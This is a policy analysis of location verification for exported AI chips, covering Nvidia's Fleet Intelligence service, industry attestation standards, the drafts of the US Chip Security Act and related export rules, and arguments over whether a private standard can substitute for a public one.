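Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper data-centre chips, which include the H100, and the two succeeding generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It performs attestation only on the two newer generations. The H100 has the necessary hardware, as its use in confidential computing shows, but the service does not support attestation on it. For now, an H100 can therefore appear on the dashboard without cryptographic proof of its identity.

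That leaves out many of the chips that smugglers are known to have moved. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs moving through regional trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware. Fleet Intelligence would not attest any of them, and of the three, only the H100 belongs to a generation that it monitors. The problem will shrink as data centres replace old hardware, but older chips will remain useful for years.

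In November 2026 Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs in four quarters. He counted both halves of each two-part chip, so the figure corresponds to about three million chips. Fleet Intelligence's 100,000 would be about 3% of those. Its share of all Nvidia data-centre GPUs in use is probably below 3%, because that total also includes Hopper chips and chips sold since.

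The 3% of chips covered are also unlikely to be representative. Until November, nearly all of their owners had chosen to enrol, mostly for help with maintenance. Someone planning to send GPUs to China would not have enrolled. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the figure roughly indicates how widely the tool has spread, but not how well it works against diversion.

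### From optional tool to condition of business

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as optional for customers. An Nvidia product page from that month calls what seems to be the same service "GPU Health", a name that doesn't refer to smuggling. Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* questioned how well an opt-in tool could thwart smugglers. Nvidia could not switch off a diverted chip even if it found one, though the data might help show how the chip got there.

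The tool became generally available in May 2026. In November, Bloomberg reported that computing companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which a company that refused to enrol would forgo. According to Tom's Hardware, enrolment remained voluntary for everyone else, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to enrol to keep their status.

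On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds specialise in renting out computing power for AI, unlike general cloud companies such as Amazon. For this one class of customer, Nvidia had therefore taken on one of the six tasks of a public standard, which is to compel adoption.

The announcement gives no start date and does not explain how auditors will check location, as TecnoAndroid notes. It is also unclear who does the checking. Nvidia describes the tool as letting customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits, while TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* describes it as letting Nvidia do the verifying. If customers prepare the reports themselves, a dishonest one could enrol most of its chips and leave out those it had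 sold on. An auditor would need an independent list of deliveries to notice the omission. Nvidia has such records for its direct sales, but chips sold through resellers can be harder to trace.

Nvidia will also keep sending people to customers' sites after delivery to confirm that the chips are still there. These visits are necessary because the software can't detect a GPU that nobody has enrolled, but they have not always settled whether chips were diverted. Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, by saying that Nvidia had studied all its deployments and "counted every one" of the GPUs. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion, which it denies. Nvidia's count may well be right, but Nvidia sold the chips, and the investigators have not treated the count as conclusive.

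TechRadar reports that Nvidia has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. Its obvious option is to cut off supply, and the threat is believable because Nvidia has reportedly removed half of the Asian companies on its list of pre-approved buyers. The threat should work well on a neocloud that expects to buy each new generation of chips, but it will do little to deter a shell company that plans to place one large order and disappear. Shell companies and research institutes may not count as neoclouds anyway, and C4ADS found smugglers using both.

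Nvidia also acted under government pressure. The announcement came the day before Huang was due to begin a series of appearances before Congress, and 11 days after new Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips took effect. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped win approval for GPUs. That company, at least, is interested in the private tool mainly because it might satisfy a public authority.

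### What other chip designers offer

Nvidia's rivals have attestation too, though much of it covers the computer's central processor rather than its AI chip. Ansari compares the main systems. Intel's older SGX protects a single program from the rest of the machine. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer of the kind cloud customers rent. Arm, which designs processors for other companies to build, has a comparable architecture that Ansari considers more useful for small devices than for data centres.

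These systems run mainly on the central processor. AMD sells AI accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, but Ansari judges the company's SEV-SNP less relevant to AI governance because its attestation is mostly on the processor side. Even when a server's processor passes attestation, the report doesn't identify the GPU installed beside it. Ansari considers Nvidia's H100 currently the most relevant design because its protected environment is on the AI chip itself.

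Google has put its own Titan security chips in its servers and helped create OpenTitan. It also designs AI chips, called TPUs, but has run most of them in its own data centres and rented out access. Google doesn't need a remote test to locate chips in its own buildings, but it would need one for TPUs it sells to others.

Intel has set a different kind of precedent by selling processors with some features turned off, which customers can later pay to unlock under a scheme called Intel On Demand. Ansari notes that this resembles "offline licensing", a proposal under which a GPU would drop to 1% of its performance when its licence expired. Chipmakers can evidently control what a chip does after they have sold it, and are willing to when customers pay for the extra function. Nvidia's insistence that its GPUs have no kill switch suggests that it expects buyers to object much more to control on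 a government's behalf.

None of these companies designed its attestation to show where a chip is. A location rule covering several chipmakers could build on SPDM and the other shared formats, but someone would still have to write the location test.

### Which mechanisms suit self-regulation

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, gives a wider view of what industry might do without being forced. It lists 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rates how well each would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty and industry self-regulation. For self-regulation, Ansari singles out four:

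- Cloud providers' records. Providers already log which chips a customer uses and for how long, since they need the information for billing.
- Trusted execution environments. These protected areas of a chip could let a developer prove something about its work, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model.
- Compute licensing as internal policy. A company could require its own internal approval before starting a training run above a certain size.
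- Cloud access control. A provider can suspend a customer or limit the chips available to it.

All four concern how people use computing power, not where the chips are. Ansari discusses location tracking mainly as a tool for agreements between states and for treaties, on the grounds that mechanisms that need hardware changes or coordination between firms are "effectively unavailable" under self-regulation.

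The Fleet Intelligence requirement fits Ansari's reasoning fairly well, even though Nvidia imposed the location tool on foreign customers before any law required it to. The tool is software for existing chips, and Nvidia did not have to coordinate with anyone.

Caliptra fits that reasoning less well, because four large companies, some of them direct competitors, agreed on a change to hardware. They did so because cloud customers wanted more secure chips and a shared design saved each company work. "Effectively unavailable" therefore seems too strong a description of mechanisms that companies can sell. It is more convincing for location checks, which mostly benefit people other than the buyer.

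The ratings are also one author's reading of the literature, not a formal survey of experts. A mechanism can suit self-regulation without being ready to use. Ansari considers trusted execution environments suitable for voluntary use but classes the version needed for governance as still requiring research and development. According to the literature Ansari reviewed, GPU versions did not yet support work spread across several chips. The largest training runs use thousands of chips.

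### Who writes, checks and punishes

The private standards differ most in the last two columns of the table below. Consortia have produced open specifications but have almost no means of punishing anyone who ignores them. The only scheme with real commercial leverage belongs to a single company.

| Layer | Standard and author | Openness | Checker | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Caliptra: AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, through OCP | Specification and circuit code public; free to license | The chipmaker; outsiders can inspect the code | None beyond lost sales |
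| Messages between components | SPDM: DMTF | Specification public; members write it | Equipment makers and their customers | Products may not work together |
| Key derivation and reference-value format | DICE and reference integrity manifests: TCG | Specifications public; members write them | Equipment makers and their customers | Verifiers may not be able to read the evidence |
| Format of the verifier's result | Entity Attestation Token: IETF | Specification public; anyone can take part | Software developers and users | Other software may not accept the result |
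| Firmware review | S.A.F.E.: OCP | Short reports public; source code private | Security firms that OCP approves and vendors pay | Lost sales, if buyers insist on a review |
| Fleet monitoring | Fleet Intelligence: Nvidia | Agent code public; Nvidia runs the service and sets the reference values | Nvidia for firmware; unclear for location, though BIS can audit | No published penalty; Nvidia can withhold partner status or chips |

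## The public standards governments are writing

Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer, but it can't fine a smuggler, and it has little leverage over a chip owner who wants nothing more from it. Governments can penalise both. The US Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of diversion check on exported AI chips. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

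### The original bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House in May 2025. Its official purpose was to require the Commerce Department to issue "standards with respect to chip security mechanisms". It defined such a mechanism broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security measure.

The bill identified the chips it covered by their numbers on the US export control list. Category 3A090 covers the most powerful AI processors, and 4A090 covers the computers that use them. Categories 3A001.z and 4A003.z cover products that belong under older entries but reach the same performance. The bill also included any successor categories, so renumbering the list would not create a loophole.

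The bill gave Commerce 180 days from enactment to require every covered chip to have mechanisms that "implement location verification" before anyone exported it, re-exported it from one foreign country to another, or transferred it within a country. The techniques had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, so Commerce could not wait for better hardware. But the bill did not specify how accurate the verification had to be, how often checks had to happen, or the minimum protection for the chip's secret key.

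Licensed exporters also had to report promptly to BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. An exporter that never looked for such information would have had little to report.

Finally, Commerce had a year to study further mechanisms, including ways to verify what kind of computation a chip was doing and ways to change how an illicitly acquired chip worked, such as by slowing or disabling it. Commerce then had two years to require any mechanisms it judged appropriate. It was also allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

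### How the text changed

Huizenga's later drafts kept this structure but gave Commerce more time and more ways to comply.

| Version | What each exported chip needs | Deadline after enactment | Reporting of diversion | Later improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | Licensed exporters must report credible information | Study within one year; Commerce must require what it selects within two more |
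| July 2025 draft | The same, but audits and company certifications can count | One year | As in May | Study within two years; Commerce must require what it selects within two more |
| August 2025 draft | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year | As in May | As in July |
| March 2026 substitute | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | One year | Commerce must require a report when the mechanism can't confirm that a chip has not been diverted | Study within two years; Commerce may require what it selects within two more |
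| June 2026 amendment | The same, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations | One year | Commerce may require such a report | As in March |

The most important change came early, in the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July. The draft listed examples of acceptable mechanisms, including timing a chip's replies to a landmark server. But it also let Commerce accept periodic on-site audits, or certifications from US companies that kept secure control of their chips. Companies could therefore use manual inspections to meet a requirement that had first seemed to call for technology.

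The July draft also dropped the studies of computation checks and of changing how smuggled chips work. It added that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch, a hardware-based location mechanism, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.

The August version, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), rewrote the bill as an amendment to that year's defence bill. The draft was unfinished, and the clause on chip records still had a drafters' question beside it in brackets: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" Both 2025 drafts also made the report on Commerce's study due a year before the study itself.

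On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, according to Huizenga's press release, *UNANIMOUS*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes its main clauses. The substitute no longer required Commerce to establish where a chip was, only whether someone had diverted it to a destination of concern. That is easier, because a quick enough reply from a chip in Osaka shows that it isn't in Shanghai, even if it doesn't show where in Japan the chip is.

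The substitute also made reporting stricter. The 2025 versions required a report only when an exporter had credible information about diversion or tampering. The March text required one whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was still in legitimate hands and a reasonable time for repairs had passed. An exporter would therefore have to report a smuggled chip that stopped responding.

### The June 2026 amendment

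Huizenga filed another version on 28 June as an amendment to the next defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) weakened that reporting duty by changing one word, so Commerce's final rule "may" include it.

The amendment defines destinations of concern as countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and any others that Commerce adds. North Korea is under embargo too, so Commerce would have to decide whether the chip in IAPS's Tokyo example passes.

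Its list of covered chips also differs, adding an encryption category, 5A002.z, but excluding central processors, network switches, and anything that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies. For instance, it could require timed replies from chips in Malaysia but accept a US cloud company's certification for its own servers in Japan.

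Several clauses protect chipmakers. The Act doesn't direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware, so a compliant check could use security features that chips already have. The clause on kill switches remains in the Act. These clauses limit what the Act directs Commerce to do, but they don't expressly forbid the department from using its other export control powers to ask for more.

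Commerce can also waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security interests. It must first find that its existing powers can't deal with the spread of foreign chips that escape the requirements, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

Any breach would count as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries criminal penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Commerce must consult companies, security experts and academics as it writes the rules. However, the amendment applies a section of the 2018 law that exempts export control decisions from the usual federal procedures for rule-making and judicial review. A chip buyer could comment on the rules but would have little chance of challenging them in court.

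### Has it passed?

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Gungor and Guldogan, *US House passes defense authorization bill*, 2026). It is unclear whether the bill included Huizenga's amendment. In November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described the Act as one of three chip bills that might go into the Senate's version.

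On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to add all three bills to the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and that leaders might release the text within days. She describes the Chip Security Act as requiring a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the bill still allows a choice of methods. Until the text is public, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether reporting is compulsory.

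Both chambers must still pass the package and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace (*The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026) that President Trump would have to sign this one almost regardless of what else it contains, because he wants the military spending it authorises.

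### What Commerce would have to decide

Later versions name more techniques than the first but specify no more of the engineering details. None gives a maximum reply time, an assumed signal speed, a minimum number of landmarks or a level of protection for the key. The Commerce Department could write these requirements itself, adopt a consensus standard if one appears, or accept a method that a chipmaker already uses.

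Commerce would have to choose quickly. The June timetable gives it 210 days from enactment to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. If the president signed the bill in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. Rehman points out that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after enactment. By then, chipmakers will have released several more generations of chips.

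Commerce would have few people for the work. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the March text, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would finalise regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and write reports for Congress. The estimate doesn't mention a testing laboratory or a network of landmark servers. With that budget, BIS would probably have to rely on industry for most of the technical work, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would be the obvious place to start.

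The choice of method also affects how easily a smuggler could cheat. Rehman, who has no legal training and wants a stricter Act, objects that "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case supports this objection. Landmark checks are harder to stage, though they miss chips that aren't switched on. Commerce may combine the two methods, and has strong reasons to do so.

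### Arguments for and against a mandate

Supporters argue mainly that restricted chips are getting past export controls. A House committee on China concluded that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they won't reach the Chinese military.

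Testimony from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since strengthened that case. On 1 December he acknowledged behind closed doors that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks (The Business Times, *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*). Huang said Nvidia had obeyed the law and had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

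Supporters also expect a mandate to help honest buyers. The 2025 texts state that better detection could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to partner countries. The June version, however, only requires Commerce to send Congress any recommendations it has for relaxing the controls.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, raised the main technical objection in March 2026, when it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that they could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account. But the company's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it hard to argue that no check is possible. It is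 still fair to call such checks "untested" against a determined smuggler.

Cost is a less convincing objection so far, although there is little evidence. The Budget Office found that the Act's direct demands on companies would cost them less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant private-sector mandate. That estimate covers only requests for information from companies that don't need a licence. It leaves out what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms, because federal law doesn't treat the conditions of an export licence as mandates.

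Other opponents fear that restrictions will help foreign rivals. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives the Chinese technology company Huawei a protected home market. His argument is against banning sales, and it applies less directly to a rule for checking where legally sold chips went. It would matter more if buyers elsewhere came to prefer chips without reporting features, which is presumably why the June text includes a waiver.

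### What Commerce has already done

The Trump administration endorsed location checks before Congress acted. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that Commerce and White House officials work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The recommendation has no legal force and sets no technical requirements. Its main effect so far has been political, since the Act's sponsors cite it as evidence that their bill carries out the president's policy.

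BIS had earlier tried to control location through conditions on data-centre operators. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, let approved companies build data centres in many countries without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, a company with the broadest approval had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and close allies, and no more than 7% in any other single country. The rule was due to take effect for most purposes on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A new government can withdraw a public standard like this one more easily than a standard that Congress has written into law.

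The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 concerns who uses chips more than where they are. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that it requires a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre operator may also need a licence to start serving such a customer with chips it already has.

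This deals with remote use, which no location check can detect. But the operator has to find out who its customers really are, and a Chinese company can hide behind a foreign subsidiary or reseller. BIS can also attach conditions to the licences, so it may be able to require location reports in individual cases without waiting for the Chip Security Act.

### NIST's location tags

US government engineers have worked on locating servers before. In *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (2015), NIST demonstrated how cloud customers could keep their data within a chosen country, using commercial products from Intel and other companies. An administrator stored a location tag in each server's Trusted Platform Module. When the server started, it sent signed evidence of its firmware and tag. The cloud's management software moved a customer's work only to servers that had passed a check of this evidence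 and had the right tag.

That method assumes an honest operator. The signature proves that nobody has altered the tag since the administrator stored it, but the server could cross a border and keep reporting its old country. Export controls must also check the owner, so later proposals time the chip's replies. NIST's work still offers a tested way to bind a location claim to a hardware key, though it was a demonstration for others to copy, not a requirement.

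### Europe and the ITU

The EU has gone further in making chip security a legal duty, though for a different purpose. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which entered into force in December 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must design products to resist unauthorised access, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix flaws during a stated support period. Since September 2026 they have also had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, giving a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

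The Act treats microprocessors with "security-related functionalities" as important products. A manufacturer can assess such a processor itself if it fully applies harmonised standards or an accepted equivalent, but otherwise needs an outside assessor. Tamper-resistant microprocessors belong to a stricter class that generally needs outside assessment even when the manufacturer applies those standards. The classification depends on a product's core function, so a GPU that merely contains a root of trust may fall outside both classes and face only the Act's general duties.

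If the harmonised standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are late, the law can still take effect, because manufacturers of important products must then go to an assessor. This is a better fallback than the EU had for its AI Act, as long as there are enough assessors. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for serious breaches. The Cyber Resilience Act protects buyers from insecure products. It does not locate chips that buyers have smuggled, though it could help a location scheme by making a chip's key harder to extract.

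The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, could develop a standard for many countries to share. Its most relevant existing work appears to be on counterfeit and stolen telecoms equipment. A 2019 recommendation, Q.5050, sets out a framework for detecting counterfeit devices, partly by checking their unique identifiers. A register of AI chips could use the same approach, but an identifier alone doesn't show where a chip is. ITU recommendations are also voluntary unless a country writes them into its own law. China is an ITU member, so it would have a say in any ITU standard for detecting chips smuggled into China.

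### Who does which task

Of these instruments, only the Chip Security Act would combine a check for diversion with penalties, but the Commerce Department would still have to write the technical part.

| Instrument | Tasks it performs | What it leaves undone or to others |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act (June 2026 text) | Sets the duty, compels adoption and punishes breach; provides for regular review and public consultation | Test method and pass mark; companies may do much of the checking |
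| BIS diffusion rule (January 2025) | Set location limits and would have enforced them | All six, since BIS abandoned it |
| Commerce rule of November 2026 | Sets a licence duty, compels compliance and punishes breach; BIS can revise it | Operators must identify their users; no technical check of location |
| AI Action Plan | None; recommends exploring location checks | All six |
| NIST geolocation work | Describes a method, which is part of writing a requirement | Checking, adoption, penalties and revision |
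| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Sets security duties, compels compliance and punishes breach; requires outside checks for some products | Detailed standards, which private bodies draft; anything about location |
| ITU recommendations | Set out methods and give member states a say in them | Checking, adoption and penalties, which depend on national law |

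## The argument that an imperfect industry standard beats none

The US government has yet to write a public standard for location checks, while Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is already in use. The case for relying on such a tool, despite its gaps, has five premises:

1. The fair comparison is with the rule a government would really produce, not with an ideal one.
2. Chipmakers understand their chips better than officials do.
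3. Companies can write and revise a standard faster than a government can.
4. A private standard can follow a product into any country, whereas a law generally stops at the border.
5. A check that smugglers can sometimes beat still makes smuggling more expensive.

Mueller and Yoo defend the first four reasons most fully, in their "second-best" argument for private standards. But they write about AI in general, from medical diagnosis to self-driving cars, and about standards that open bodies write by consensus. Checking a chip's location is a much narrower problem, and Fleet Intelligence belongs to one company. Some of the reasons are therefore weaker here, while others support a kind of standard that Mueller and Yoo don't defend.

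### Comparing real alternatives

The idea behind the first premise comes from a dispute about who should pay for research. The economist Kenneth Arrow had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention, so the government or another body that doesn't seek profit should finance it. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that studying the market alone couldn't show whether the government would do better. He called Arrow's method the "nirvana approach", and economists now usually call it the nirvana fallacy. In *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank in Canada, compares it to a skating judge who watches only one of two contestants and gives the prize to the other.

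Demsetz thought that this approach encouraged further mistakes, and two of them are easy to make about chips. The "free lunch" fallacy is to treat something costly as free. For example, someone might assume that a public location standard comes with a testing laboratory and a network of landmark servers, though neither appears in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate. The "people could be different" fallacy is to rely on people behaving better than they do. Anyone who expects smugglers to enrol their own chips in Fleet Intelligence, and so be caught, is making that mistake.

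Industry can also commit the nirvana fallacy when it argues against a public rule. Trade associations want location checks "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act takes effect. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. That objection is fair, but Commerce should still run smaller trials first, including some in which the chip's owner tries to cheat.

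Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a complete comparison would include combinations of public and private rules, but for lack of space they mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. For chips, combinations like FIPS 140 are among the most realistic options. Demsetz's advice to compare real institutions is sound, but it is not a reason to presume that private ones are better.

### What chipmakers know

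Mueller and Yoo doubt that regulators can ever match the technical knowledge spread across private companies. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, and the people who build a system are usually the first to see how it fails. The knowledge gap is even wider for chips, since Nvidia keeps much of its chip design secret and BIS would have few people to study it.

But a company that knows how to build a strict check may not want one. Mueller and Yoo accept that companies can use their knowledge to steer a standard towards their own interests, and that less expert participants may not notice. They expect rivalry to limit the damage, since chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers want different things. Rivalry can do that in a committee, but not when Nvidia designs a tool alone, and Nvidia earns money from the customers the tool is supposed to check.

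A regulator also needs less expertise for rules on chip location than for most AI rules. Mueller and Yoo argue that governments can't easily regulate AI by its results because its risks are hard to measure, unlike air pollution, where a regulator can set a numerical limit on emissions. A chip's location, like emissions, is easier to measure than bias in a hiring program. A government can demand evidence that a chip is outside China without specifying how the chip must produce it. It would still need engineers to find out whether owners can fake the evidence, but those engineers could work outside government.

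### Two public failures

Governments have also set bad security standards. Mueller and Yoo cite the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a government back door. With each encrypted conversation, the device sent a block of data that let officials recover the key. A 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, was supposed to stop users from tampering with that block. The computer scientist Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could keep trying false blocks until one passed the check. The user would then have strong encryption without officials being able to recover the key. Few people bought the device, and the government abandoned it within a few years.

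The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks differ from the Clipper chip because they need no new hardware, can't read a user's data and leave companies in control of the process. The second difference matters most because it removes the main objection to Clipper. But location checks could still repeat Clipper's technical failure if owners found an easy way to fake a pass.

The other failure, Dual_EC, did more lasting harm because people used it. It was a method for generating random numbers, which encryption systems need for their secret keys. NIST included it in a 2006 standard, with two fixed constants that came from the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that anyone who had chosen the constants in a particular way could predict the rest of the output after seeing a little of it. NIST kept the method anyway. In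 September 2013 newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the NSA had planted the weakness. That month NIST advised against using Dual_EC, and in 2014 it removed the method from its recommendations.

A similar flaw could defeat a location check. If a smuggler could predict the random number in the verifier's challenge, a chip in Shanghai could sign its reply in advance and send it to a computer beside the landmark in Osaka. That computer could then answer the challenge almost at once, and the chip would seem to be in Japan.

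In both cases the NSA wanted access to data that the standard was meant to protect. A shortage of expertise doesn't explain either failure well, because the agency employed some of the world's best cryptographers. Private institutions didn't reliably guard against Dual_EC either. ISO and IEC included the method in a standard of their own, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. Scrutiny by outsiders exposed both designs. That counts in favour of publishing a standard in full, whoever writes it, and against a service like Nvidia's, whose method for judging location nobody outside the company can examine.

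### Are companies faster?

Mueller and Yoo say regulators move slowly, partly because they must consult and analyse before they act, and partly because they learn about new technology late. Companies are less likely to be surprised by products they are building themselves. European officials, by contrast, spent more than a year drafting the AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would have one use, then had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared.

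Private committees can be slow too, as the EU found when the harmonised standards for its AI Act ran late. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examines whether commercial interests slowed the IETF's committees between 1993 and 2003. In that period the internet changed from a research network into a business, and the share of IETF participants from private companies rose from about 50% to over 80%.

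Committees might also have slowed down because the technology was becoming more complex. To separate the two causes, Simcoe compared documents that the IETF endorses as standards with those it publishes only for information or experiment. Both kinds go through the same process, often in the same committee, but companies have much less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. If complexity were the cause, both kinds should have taken longer as more companies joined.

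Only the standards took longer as private-sector participation rose. Each additional percentage point of participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the other documents, so a rise of 30 points added about 234 days, or nearly eight months. The estimate falls to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compares documents within the same committee, and rises to 12.3 when he allows for controversial proposals that may have switched between standards and the other documents. Across these estimates, a 30-point rise adds between about five months and a year.

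Some of this time may have been well spent, because in Simcoe's model a committee that waits can end up with better technology. The wait becomes wasteful when each member wants its own design to win and has no cheap way to compensate the losers. A committee on chip location could easily have this problem. If it chose a method built around Nvidia's attestation service, AMD and Google might have to redesign their products or rely on a competitor. Simcoe also found that standards with academic or non-profit authors took three to six months longer, so including people who might speak for the public could add delay.

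The average IETF standard in Simcoe's data took 774 days, a little over two years. At that pace, a committee that started work on the day the Chip Security Act became law would finish more than a year after Commerce's deadline. Commerce might miss the deadline too, and the long revision of FIPS 140 shows how slow a public standard can be. Simcoe doesn't compare private committees with governments, so his study can't show which is faster.

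A single company avoids these negotiations. Within a year of announcing its monitoring tool, Nvidia said that many foreign customers would have to use it. Neither Congress nor a consortium is likely to move that fast. But Nvidia could do so because it didn't need the consent of rivals, customers or anyone else. Mueller and Yoo defend private standards on the assumption that such groups take part. A defender of industry standards therefore can't claim both Nvidia's speed and an open committee's legitimacy for the same standard.

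Setting a standard quickly also carries risks. In the 1980s, ISO tried to design a complete set of network standards before engineers had tested them. Many governments backed the project, but the result was too complicated, and the IETF's simpler protocols won. Mueller and Yoo attribute the IETF's success to its practice of judging working systems before approving a standard. A location standard would benefit from the same practice, because the published tests are still small.

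### Crossing borders

A government can normally command only people within its territory, but companies in any country can adopt a private standard. Mueller and Yoo concede that an international agreement to align national laws might harmonise rules more than private standards could. They doubt that governments will reach one soon, and point to the 2023 collapse of digital trade negotiations at the World Trade Organization.

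For AI chips, private standards have less of an advantage because US export law already applies abroad. An owner may need permission to re-export a chip or transfer it within a country. But the law is hard to enforce, since BIS can't easily inspect a warehouse in another country. Nvidia can threaten to cut off supply to customers abroad, but this works only on those who want to keep buying.

Foreign governments may not see a company's tool as independent of its home government. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered Nvidia's software before its release, when the company planned to make it optional. According to the report, American calls for location checks had led China's top cybersecurity regulator to question Nvidia about whether its products contained backdoors that would let the United States bypass their security. Nvidia strongly denied it, and software experts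 said the company could add location checks without making its chips less secure.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to discourage purchases from Nvidia, so its suspicion doesn't show how buyers in Malaysia or Brazil would react. But it does show that having industry write the standard does little to prevent suspicion when the US government is asking for the same function. A public mandate might arouse even more suspicion, and its supporters have overstated the safeguards. The CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the clause it quotes only avoids requiring a kill switch.

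A consensus standard from an international body would look more neutral, but governments compete in those bodies too. Gorman, Kamath and colleagues (2026) report in *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* that by 2024 China held 763 ISO committee memberships, more than any other country. Chinese experts would be entitled to join a committee on AI chips, even one working on how to detect chips smuggled to China. In the same volume, Shotaro Nagino urges Japan, the United States and Europe to prepare to refuse international standards that threaten their economic security. If countries follow that advice, the reach of private standards will also be limited by national borders.

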